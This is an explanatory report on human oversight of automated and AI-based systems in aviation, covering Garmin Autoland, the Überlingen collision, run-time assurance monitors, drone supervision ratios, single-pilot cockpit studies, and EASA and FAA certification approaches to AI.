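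Autoland's first emergency use was on 20 December 2025, but neither pilot was incapacitated, according to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. FlightGlobal reports that the pilots chose to leave both systems engaged because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. They monitored the systems, ready to take over, and Autoland landed the aircraft near Denver.

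The automated broadcasts nevertheless told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) recounts that another pilot heard one of the crew report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The system could not tell an unconscious pilot from one who had decided to let it continue. A message such as "no pilot response detected" would have been more accurate and would have left open the possibility that somebody was still in charge.

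Buffalo River also called the emergency systems "all-or-nothing" and gave this as one reason the crew left them on. The crew could have cancelled Autoland with one button, but would then have had to manage the descent and approach themselves in difficult conditions. A better design might let the system keep flying the aircraft while a conscious crew chooses the airport and handles the radio.

The operator has an interest in defending its pilots' decision, and the FAA was still investigating when the operator gave this account. In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of working in any one emergency. The intended case, a pilot who cannot respond, also remained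 untested outside trials.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, and both had TCAS. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. His main telephone line was out of service, maintenance had degraded a ground-based conflict alert, and he noticed the conflict late.

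| Time before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 seconds | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The 757 crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction, but the controller does not take it in |
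| 8 seconds | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The 757 crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet.

Either instruction could have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed instead, the 757's descent would have increased the separation. The danger came from two sources of instructions that were not linked. TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft but had no way to receive the controller's instructions, and the controller could not see what TCAS had instructed.

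German investigators blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, but also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's guidance gave great weight to the controller's instructions. In 2003, ICAO explicitly gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

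In the last half minute before a possible collision, TCAS is a better guide than the controller because it updates frequently and coordinates instructions between aircraft. But having a clear rule about which to follow was probably more important than which one was chosen. The rule still doesn't cover every case. An aircraft flying under Emergency Autoland does not respond to TCAS instructions, and the Civil Aviation Authority warns that the other aircraft may receive a reversed instruction partway through its manoeuvre.

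### Run-time assurance

A trained model is difficult to verify, but a simple check on what it does may not be. Run-time assurance builds on this difference. Engineers pair a complex function with a monitor and a simple backup, both of which they can test thoroughly, and the monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The complex function proposes a command, such as a heading and speed.
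2. The monitor checks that its own data are valid, then predicts where the aircraft will be if it follows the command until the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from that position.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If it could not, or the data are invalid, control switches to the backup.
5. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre, such as stopping, climbing or holding level, and the display notifies the pilot.
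6. The complex function gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside its limits, so that control does not flip back and forth.

Suppose a trained model is steering a drone at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor takes another 0.4 seconds to check and switch, which adds 8 metres, and the position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 63 metres from the edge. This guarantees that the drone stays inside only if the engineers' assumptions about the backup are right. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 80 metres and could overshoot by 17.

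The NASA software that LeClair and colleagues tested has this structure. Auto GCAS on the F-16 is similar, but the pilot takes the place of the complex function. In both cases the monitor can work without identifying why the command was dangerous. This is especially useful for machine learning, because engineers can protect an aircraft from a model's worst commands without explaining or fully verifying the model, as long as they can state the danger as a limit and measure how close the aircraft is to it. Terrain, speed, bank angle and airspace boundaries suit this approach.

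The method misses errors that stay within the limits. A model that guides an aircraft smoothly to the wrong runway, or recommends an airport that is about to fill up, may never approach a limit on height or speed. The method also fails if the backup has no safe state to reach.

A more serious weakness is that the model and its monitor may rely on the same data. Suppose the model would breach a limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent a breach once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, a breach occurs once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the model's breaches come from bad data that also cause the monitor to miss them, a breach occurs about every 100,000 hours, or 100 times as often. A monitor for camera-based landing guidance should therefore get the aircraft's position from a source other than the camera.

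Even with independent data, a simple monitor can contain a mistake. The check that failed on Qantas 72 was a short, explicit rule. Verification can show that a monitor follows its specification, but the specification may omit the situation in which the monitor fails.

The designer must decide in advance who prevails if the backup takes over and the pilot disagrees. Otherwise, the cockpit could face the same kind of conflict over which instruction to follow that preceded the Überlingen collision. Where a pilot is on board and has time to act, the ability to override the backup is a useful defence against a faulty monitor, but it is much less useful in the last second or two before impact.

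### When the system judges the pilot's decision

Objective HF-07 in EASA's 2024 concept paper reverses the usual direction of oversight. An AI-based system should be able to detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist them. The objective does not call for the system to take over.

It is difficult to define a poor decision. One option is to look for a measurable danger. A system on the Asiana flight at San Francisco could have compared the aircraft's falling airspeed with the speed needed to land, without having to infer what the pilots were thinking. The other option is to flag any decision that differs from the one the system would have made. In the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this test would have flagged the pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic, although they had assessed the situation better than the tool.

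Measurable danger is a safer basis for intervening than a judgment that the pilot's decision is poor, but it appears later. A poor choice of airport may not show up as low fuel for half an hour, and by then the better airports could be out of reach. For such decisions, the system could point out a specific problem, such as the chosen runway being too short if the brakes are wet. The pilot can check that, whereas a message that the decision is "poor" only adds a second opinion at a busy moment.

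Such an alert can also put pressure on a pilot who is right. At Level 2 the end user remains accountable, and after an accident a recording of an ignored alert would look damning. Some pilots would follow the alert to protect themselves, which would undermine oversight. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) proposes that such systems record the information they used and the alternatives they evaluated. For HF-07, these records would let investigators judge the alert as well as the pilot.

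Overruling a pilot requires much stronger grounds than alerting one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has such grounds because the danger is measurable, the manoeuvre is short, and almost no conscious pilot would want the aircraft to continue towards the ground. None of this applies when the pilot and the system disagree about a diversion, so EASA is right to leave that decision with the pilot.

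## Oversight from the ground and of several aircraft at once

A remote pilot depends on a data link to monitor and control an aircraft. Pilots on board can also sense some problems directly. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study of airliners with one pilot at the controls, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) list noise, vibration and smoke among the signs of an engine failure, and note that a burning smell may be the only sign of a fire. A remote pilot has none of these cues unless the aircraft has a suitable sensor and the ground station shows its readings.

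### When the link is slow or fails

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds. Information from the aircraft and the remote pilot's command each make this trip, so the response to a problem is delayed by almost half a second, plus any delay in the equipment. This hardly matters when choosing a new route, but it makes flying by hand difficult, because the pilot may correct an error, see no effect and correct it again. Remote pilots therefore often choose a route or height and leave fine control to software on the aircraft.

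Delay also means the pilot must see a hazard from further away. Suppose a drone is flying towards a crane at 20 metres per second and needs 50 metres to stop. If the pilot takes four seconds to notice the crane and respond, the drone must be at least 130 metres away when the crane comes into view. A total link delay of two seconds raises this to 170 metres.

If the link fails completely, the pilot can't see what the drone is doing or override it, so the drone has to follow instructions loaded beforehand. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), its guidance on drone operations, lists uploading a lost-link procedure among the pre-flight checks. It also recommends that operators plan for partial failures, such as a slow link or drifting satellite positioning, and have a way to detect each one.

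A lost-link procedure chosen before take-off can become dangerous during the flight. "Return to base" is a sensible default until a storm moves between the drone and its base. The ground station should show what the drone would do if the link failed now, so the pilot can change the procedure while the link still works.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise:

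fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes without help and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The pilot spends a minute on each drone in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This estimate leaves the pilot no spare time and assumes that the drones need help at regular intervals. Suppose instead that the drones need help at random times and interventions vary in length, with the same averages of nine minutes and one minute. With ten drones, about 78% of requests would come while the pilot was busy with another drone, and the average wait would be about two minutes. With five drones, the average wait would fall to about half a minute.

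Experiments also suggest that operators need some idle time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at a time and redirect them in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, and the results suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. In the regular rotation above, a 70% limit would allow seven drones instead of ten. Redirecting missiles is a different job from supervising deliveries, so the 70% figure is more likely to carry over than the number of vehicles.

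A storm can greatly reduce the number of drones one pilot can manage. Suppose five of the ten drones are heading into a storm and must change course within five minutes. Rerouting each one takes three minutes, because the pilot has to check the weather, the battery and other traffic. When time runs out, the pilot has rerouted one drone, is still working on the second and hasn't started on the other three. The five drones outside the storm may also need help. When an event affects many aircraft at once, the number a pilot can handle is roughly the warning time divided by the time each intervention takes. In this example, the pilot can finish rerouting only one drone in time, even though the fan-out is ten.

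With fifteen minutes' warning, the pilot could reroute all five drones in turn. A single command to the whole group would be faster but would spread any mistake to every drone. The most dependable protection is a safe default for each drone, such as landing at a prepared site. The number of drones per pilot should then depend on how many can safely use that default at the same time.

Unnecessary interventions also reduce capacity. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment with remote operators of automated vehicles. Their display estimated the probability that each vehicle needed help, showed a timer when one stopped, and gave a visual alert after it had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers sometimes removed the alert, expecting operators to miss vehicles that needed help, but the operators became more likely to intervene. The paper concludes that clear feedback can reassure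 people that doing nothing is acceptable.

The finding may not transfer directly to aircraft, since a stopped road vehicle can usually wait, while a hovering drone is using up its battery. Even so, if a pilot steps in twice as often as necessary, so that each drone goes only four and a half minutes between interventions, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

### Rules for flying several drones

European rules set no single limit on the number of drones per pilot. For operations in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, the operator assesses the risk and applies to a national authority. The authorisation form has a field for the permitted ratio of remote pilots to aircraft. The standard risk assessment covers one or several drones, and its target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It excludes flights carrying people and leaves the risk of collisions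 between drones to a future revision, although EASA expects operators to plan how to keep their own drones apart.

When drones fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, EASA recommends examining common-mode failures, in which one cause affects several aircraft. The same analysis makes sense for any drones that share a pilot or ground station. Suppose a ground station fails once in 10,000 hours. Ten drones with separate stations would lose one link about every 1,000 hours, while ten drones sharing a station would lose all ten links at once about every 10,000 hours. The average rate of lost links per flight hour is the same, but the shared station creates ten emergencies at once, so the average alone is not enough to justify a ratio of drones to pilots.

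In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones let a person pilot only one drone at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight without individual waivers. Its September 2025 automation framework discusses "one pilot to many" operations but sets principles instead of requirements. One principle is that the description of an aircraft system should include its ground control stations and outside services, with a single integrator responsible for the whole. This would help with failures of the link between pilot and drone, for which neither the drone's manufacturer nor the link provider may otherwise take responsibility.

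Air taxis will probably reach this stage later in Europe. EASA expects the first ones to have a pilot on board and later ones to be unmanned. A ground pilot would then be responsible for passengers, so a default such as a controlled crash would no longer be acceptable.

### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's proposed third issue of its AI concept paper covers AI systems that nobody monitors continuously, such as those at Level 3 ("advanced automation"). EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026.

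According to mefby's summary, the proposal describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3 systems. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system", designed to emulate an attentive person, does the monitoring. EASA intends both to meet the requirement for effective human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act.

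Remote oversight can work only for problems that trigger an alert. If a trained model guides a drone to the wrong landing site with high confidence, and so without triggering an alert, the supervisor may learn of it from the customer. When an alert does come, the supervisor may not have looked at that aircraft for an hour, so the alert has to come early enough to allow for the link delay, any wait while the supervisor deals with another aircraft, and the time needed to work out what is happening.

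Delegated oversight avoids these delays, but its reliability depends on what the watching system has to recognise. If the system only checks measurable limits, such as height and distance from a boundary, it is a form of run-time assurance, and engineers can test it thoroughly. If it has to detect everything an attentive person would notice, it may need its own trained model, whose errors could be as hard to predict as those of the system it watches.

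Whether this is still human oversight is open to dispute. One answer is that people remain in charge because they design the watching system, set its limits, approve it and review its performance. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain, a software expert at EASA, said of the agency's AI levels that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight". He explained that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level. A machine also does not get bored and can respond to a danger that develops too fast for any person.

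The opposing answer is that overseeing a design is different from overseeing a flight. Article 14 concerns systems in use, and when Soudain spoke, EASA defined Level 3B as automation that a person could not override. Designers can also prepare the monitoring system only for problems they have thought of. Pilots have traditionally handled the others, but the FAA notes that this becomes difficult or impossible once the pilots' tasks are performed autonomously.

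The second answer is more convincing for an individual flight. If no person can notice, understand and correct a problem in time, that flight has no human oversight, however good the monitoring system is. People can still exercise valuable control over the fleet. For example, a manager who sees three drones land in the wrong place can ground the other fifty.

Delegated oversight can still be safe. The F-16's automatic pull-up, for example, works because it does not wait for a pilot who may be unconscious. But a manufacturer should have to justify a monitoring system by showing how many failures it catches, not by calling it "oversight". Responsibility also needs to be settled in advance. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The World Economic Forum article on air taxis similarly argues that certifying the machine is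 not enough unless its authority is also defined.

### Fewer pilots in airliner cockpits

A related question for airlines is whether automation can replace one of the two pilots in the cockpit. Manufacturers proposed two ideas to EASA. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for long periods of solo cruise, and that new systems and procedures could make up for the missing pilot. Extended minimum-crew operations could reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, which now often carry a third or fourth so that the crew can rest.

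EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, and ran a large survey and two simulator experiments. In June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations.

One reason is that a second pilot is good at noticing when the first is ill. In an earlier simulation, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect incapacitation. A colleague can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or a strange command, and can ask what is wrong. The researchers judged that cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors could not yet match this, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical commands would be slow to detect a problem during the cruise,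 when even a healthy pilot may enter no commands for a long time.

The sleeping pilot also needs time to become alert after waking. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, and an airliner flying at 450 knots covers about 260 nautical miles in that time. The experimental procedure barred the waking pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this hard to follow, particularly when the waking pilot was the captain. The rule is difficult to enforce in an emergency, but people are also poor at judging for themselves whether they have recovered.

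Nobody checks a solo pilot's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The pilot flying also has to stay strapped in for a segment of 120 to 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

Some results were more favourable to the manufacturers. Solo pilots reported a comfortable workload, although they were bored. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo segment as they did in normal operations. This is weak evidence because the experiment was small and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

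The manufacturers can also point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. But the proposed segments are about three times as long as a nap, and airlines would plan them as a routine part of the flight.

Pilots' associations welcomed the study. In a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations said it validated pilots' concerns and warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Tim Perry, the Canadian president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told AviTrader that two pilots on the flight deck is "the most safe". The commercial case may be weaker than the associations suppose, since Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless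 regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of such a change.

The study supports the associations' concerns but does not show how much more dangerous solo cruise would be. The researchers had no details from manufacturers of the systems meant to support crews during handovers, so they could not estimate how well these would work. They also looked for situations in which one pilot could not match two, whereas manufacturers aim for equivalent safety overall. A new cockpit could be worse at detecting illness and still be safer overall if it prevented enough other accidents. But a manufacturer making this argument has to supply the data, and EASA is right not to assume the result.

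EASA will reconsider single-pilot operations only after developers have built and rigorously tested "smart cockpits" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. EASA does not expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*.

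## Showing that oversight works, before and after approval

A manufacturer that relies on a person to catch a system's failures has to show the regulator that the person can do it. This is part of assurance, the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety. Aviation's assurance methods are strict for equipment failures, which engineers can count, and much looser for the crew's response.

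### How a safety assessment counts the crew

Section 25.1309 of the European and American certification rules for large aeroplanes limits how often a failure may occur, based on how severe its effects would be. The accompanying guidance gives approximate rates.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
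| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to do their tasks accurately or completely, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

A failure counts as more severe if it overloads the crew and less severe if they can correct it. Under the guidance, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can do so in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The assessment gives the crew's response either full credit or none, so if these conditions hold, it assumes that every crew would respond correctly.

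Crediting the crew's response can greatly change the result of a safety assessment. Suppose a function fails once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft crashes if the crew do nothing. Without credit for the crew, the failure is classed as catastrophic and is a thousand times too frequent. With credit, it may be classed as only major, and it is then ten times rarer than required. But if crews actually miss one such failure in 20, the aircraft crashes once in 20 million hours. That is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, although the assessment shows a tenfold margin.

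MCAS was the function behind the two 737 MAX accidents. Boeing classed its unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. That classification made it easier to justify a design that depended on one sensor.

### Why regulators don't accept a probability of human error

Regulators do not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the guidance on section 25.1309 rules out replacing the assumption with a number, such as a 5% chance that the crew miss the failure.

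Other industries do attempt this calculation. Analysts of nuclear power plants have used human reliability analysis since at least the 1980s. They start from a basic error rate for a task and adjust it for factors like stress and poor displays. It is doubtful that the result can be trusted to the precision aviation needs, because an error rate depends on the whole situation and not just on the pilot. In the 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues, for example, the same pilots diagnosed some instrument faults far more often than others. A new AI-based system would create situations for which no error rates exist.

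Accepting numerical estimates of how often crews miss failures would also tempt manufacturers to claim low ones. If a system fails once in a million hours and its manufacturer claims that crews miss only one failure in 1,000, the calculated crash rate is one in a billion hours, which is just acceptable. Checking that claim would take thousands of trials.

The regulators are right to refuse these figures, but assuming that the human will act correctly amounts to assuming a miss rate of zero. A better approach is to use tests to estimate an upper limit on the miss rate, without claiming to know its exact value.

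### Designing for crew error

Section 25.1302 avoids the problem by regulating the design. EASA adopted it for large aeroplanes in 2007, and the FAA followed in 2013. Flight deck equipment must give the crew the controls and information they need, in a clear form and in time to use them. Its behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous wherever that matters to the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors a trained crew can reasonably be expected to make. This requirement does not cover poor manual flying skills or deliberate misconduct.

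An applicant needs to show that pilots can detect and undo a mistake such as selecting the wrong runway, or that the mistake does little harm. It can do this with analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests, and does not need to know how often pilots will make the mistake.

The "predictable" requirement is difficult for machine learning to meet because neither the crew nor the developers can predict every output of a trained model. The most promising approach is to make the consequences of those outputs predictable instead. A diversion assistant whose rankings are sometimes odd may still comply if it cannot change the route by itself and the crew can see which information each ranking uses.

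Air traffic controllers have less protection. Research projects in the SESAR programme follow a human performance assurance process, but suppliers outside it have no European design rule like 25.1302 to meet.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA have manufacturers revisit safety assessments that relied on immediate and correct pilot action. Manufacturers should consider all the alerts and indications that a failure could set off at the same time. The board also asked for better methods, developed with human factors experts, for checking assumptions about pilots.

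In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes and to ensure that those assessments account for realistic pilot response times. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. This requirement addresses a known failure, because the FAA had incomplete information about MCAS.

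Starting in December 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritize them. Congress then exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX, but in exchange required changes across the MAX fleet, including an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence a false stall warning.

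A revised version of the US rule, section 25.1309, took effect in September 2024 and brought it closer to Europe's. It requires that crews receive information about unsafe conditions in time to correct them, and that designers minimise crew errors that could create further hazards.

These reforms are useful, but neither the Act nor the revised rule sets a response time that manufacturers must use. That is sensible, because the right figure depends on the failure. However, a claim that a response time is "realistic" is only as reliable as the test supporting it, and a manufacturer could still choose four seconds because it has always used that figure.

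### EASA's draft rules for AI

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which the agency uses to put draft rules out for comment. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight.

EASA first planned a binding "Part AI" within the aviation regulations, but cancelled it in favour of "detailed specifications", a form of soft law, according to the minutes of a meeting with national authorities (*MAB Minutes of the Meeting*, 2025). The aim is to let aviation companies meet the AI Act's requirements through approval processes they already use. The AI Act provision behind the draft covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management, and EASA wants the European Commission to extend it to other areas, such as the continuing airworthiness of aircraft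 in service.

The draft applies to Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it adjusts the amount of assurance to the system's authority and potential harm. Explanations and human-centred design should let operators understand a system's limits and "safely intervene when necessary".

*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the draft on the drone blog 120magl, explains that applicants rate each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact, and that the rating determines how much assurance work they must do. The specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers explanations during operation, shared situation awareness, the division of tasks between person and system, and error management. The blog's example is an assistant that suggests how to keep aircraft apart, explains its reasoning and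 lets controllers override it instantly. The speed of the override does not show whether a controller would know in time that the suggestion was wrong.

For controllers, the draft could partly fill the gap left by the missing design rule. Somewhat oddly, an AI-based assistant would then have to meet human factors requirements that a conventional tool on the same desk would not.

120magl also lists what the draft leaves out, notably systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. This fits EASA's own account of a cautious start. But whether a failure is catastrophic can depend on the crew. If camera-based guidance steers an aircraft towards a point beside the runway, the aircraft crashes if the pilot follows it, but a pilot who notices the error abandons the landing. A manufacturer could bring such a system within the draft's scope by assuming the pilot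 would notice, which is the same kind of assumption that failed on the MAX. EASA could prevent this by requiring test evidence whenever an assumption about the crew's response moves a system out of the catastrophic class.

Organisations also use AI tools internally, for example to check maintenance records. EASA suggests that such a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is a high standard if taken literally, because an inspector who sees the tool's answer before looking at the record is open to automation bias, and so is not fully independent.

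### Objections and progress

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people "must remain the sole decision-making authority". It cautioned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable there. It also warned that an AI-based system may produce a made-up answer outside its operational design domain (ODD) without alerting the user.

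The last point is the strongest, because a person cannot catch an error that looks like ordinary good advice without another source of information. The objection to giving AI any operational authority is harder to defend. Autopilots already fly most of a typical airline flight, and some F-16 pilots are alive because a system acted without their input. Each grant of authority should depend on how much evidence supports it, so the association's demand that AI meet the same standards as other systems is reasonable.

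National authorities raised practical concerns with EASA just before the draft came out. Spain asked about the burden on its staff and the need to train inspectors. EASA answered that the current focus was on design, not national authorities, though an expansion might require more training. Cyprus feared that rules arriving in 2027 would already be out of date. EASA said it was trying to move faster and, in the meantime, was issuing special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

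Public comments closed in March 2026, and six months later EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Until then, the 2024 concept paper serves as guidance, and EASA can apply the paper's objectives to an individual certification project through a formal review item. Applicants therefore negotiate much of what they must show about oversight case by case.

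### The FAA's approach and the industry standard

Unlike EASA, the FAA has not proposed a general AI rule. Its 2024 roadmap calls for an incremental approach within the existing safety system, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it relies on standards written by industry. The FAA's 2025 framework places AI under the same categories as any other automation.

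One advantage is that a manufacturer cannot avoid scrutiny by arguing that its software isn't AI. A rule that covered only AI would not have applied to MCAS. The disadvantage is that existing development standards are insufficient for machine learning, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains. EASA's framework addresses that gap, but it sets objectives without specifying how to meet them.

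Industry is supposed to supply the methods. SAE International, a US engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product is a standard for developing machine-learning systems, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

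The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors, ER-43, with the same target date. Splitting the work makes sense for specialists, but a manufacturer could come to treat the standard as the real requirement and the report as optional, even though a perfectly documented model can still give advice that no pilot would think to question.

The technical work does matter to oversight, especially the definition of the ODD, because any ODD warning depends on it. Werner and colleagues propose a step-by-step method for deriving an ODD from a description of the system's users, tasks and surroundings. They tried it on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress the large tables behind ACAS X, and the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts for the same use. The method also involves writing scenarios in which the system is outside its intended conditions.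 Those scenarios would be a good starting point for testing people as well as software.

### From requirements to evidence

The European research project HAIKU developed a human factors method specifically for AI. The method sets out detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to the readiness of the organisation, and designers can apply more of them as a system matures. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes four aviation cases in which the project tried its approach. In one, an AI assistant supports a lone pilot in an emergency, and in another, an assistant advises a crew that has to divert unexpectedly. The project's test cases involve licensed pilots and controllers.

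A set of requirements is good for finding questions that a design team forgot to ask, early enough to change the design. It cannot show how often people will catch a wrong answer. A team could meet every requirement on explanations and training and still find that half its crews accept a bad recommendation. Measuring this requires giving crews bad recommendations and observing how they respond.

### A test for a diversion assistant

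FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 AI conference. According to Ryan, the company said, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That statement describes the pilot's authority, but a test of oversight would examine whether pilots use that authority when such an assistant is wrong.

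The participants should be ordinary airline crews with a range of experience, trained on the assistant only as much as they would be in service. Test pilots and people who helped design the system know too much about how it fails. Each crew would first fly several simulated flights with good advice, so that complacency has time to develop.

The failure comes late in a long night flight. The destination closes while the crew are dealing with a sick passenger and a busy radio frequency. The assistant recommends an airport with good weather, a long runway and a hospital nearby, but the runway will close for maintenance before the aircraft arrives. Everything the assistant displays is true, but its data omit the closure, which appears in the notices the crew received before departure. The crew have 25 minutes to choose another airport before fuel rules out the better alternatives.

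Nobody should tell the crew that a failure is coming, or pause the simulator to ask what they have noticed, because the question would alert them to the failure. A crew of two will say aloud much of what they are thinking, and researchers can interview them afterwards about the rest.

| Step | Evidence that the crew completed it |
| --- | --- |
| Notice | They question the recommendation or look for information that could contradict it |
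| Understand | They identify the runway closure as the problem |
| Decide | They choose an airport that will be open |
| Act | They change the route and inform air traffic control within the 25 minutes |
| Recover | The aircraft is on a stable route with enough fuel in reserve |

Other crews should fly the same scenario with a sound recommendation. Otherwise an assistant that nobody trusts would pass easily, because crews would reject everything it recommended. A third group flying without the assistant would show whether the assistant makes the closure harder to spot. It could, because a crew planning the diversion themselves might read the notices routinely.

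Measuring each step helps the designer decide what to fix. In a hypothetical test, 60 crews face the bad recommendation. Of these, 51 question it, 39 find the closure, 37 choose a suitable airport, and 36 (60%) act in time and recover. The largest loss is the 12 crews that question the recommendation but don't find the closure. A louder alert would do little for them because they are already suspicious, but a line on the screen reading "runway closures not checked" might help most of them.

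### How many trials are enough

Every crew in a small test may catch a failure that crews sometimes miss. If crews miss it with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 trials, that chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so a test in which all 60 crews catch the failure still allows, at 95% confidence, a true miss rate of almost 5%.

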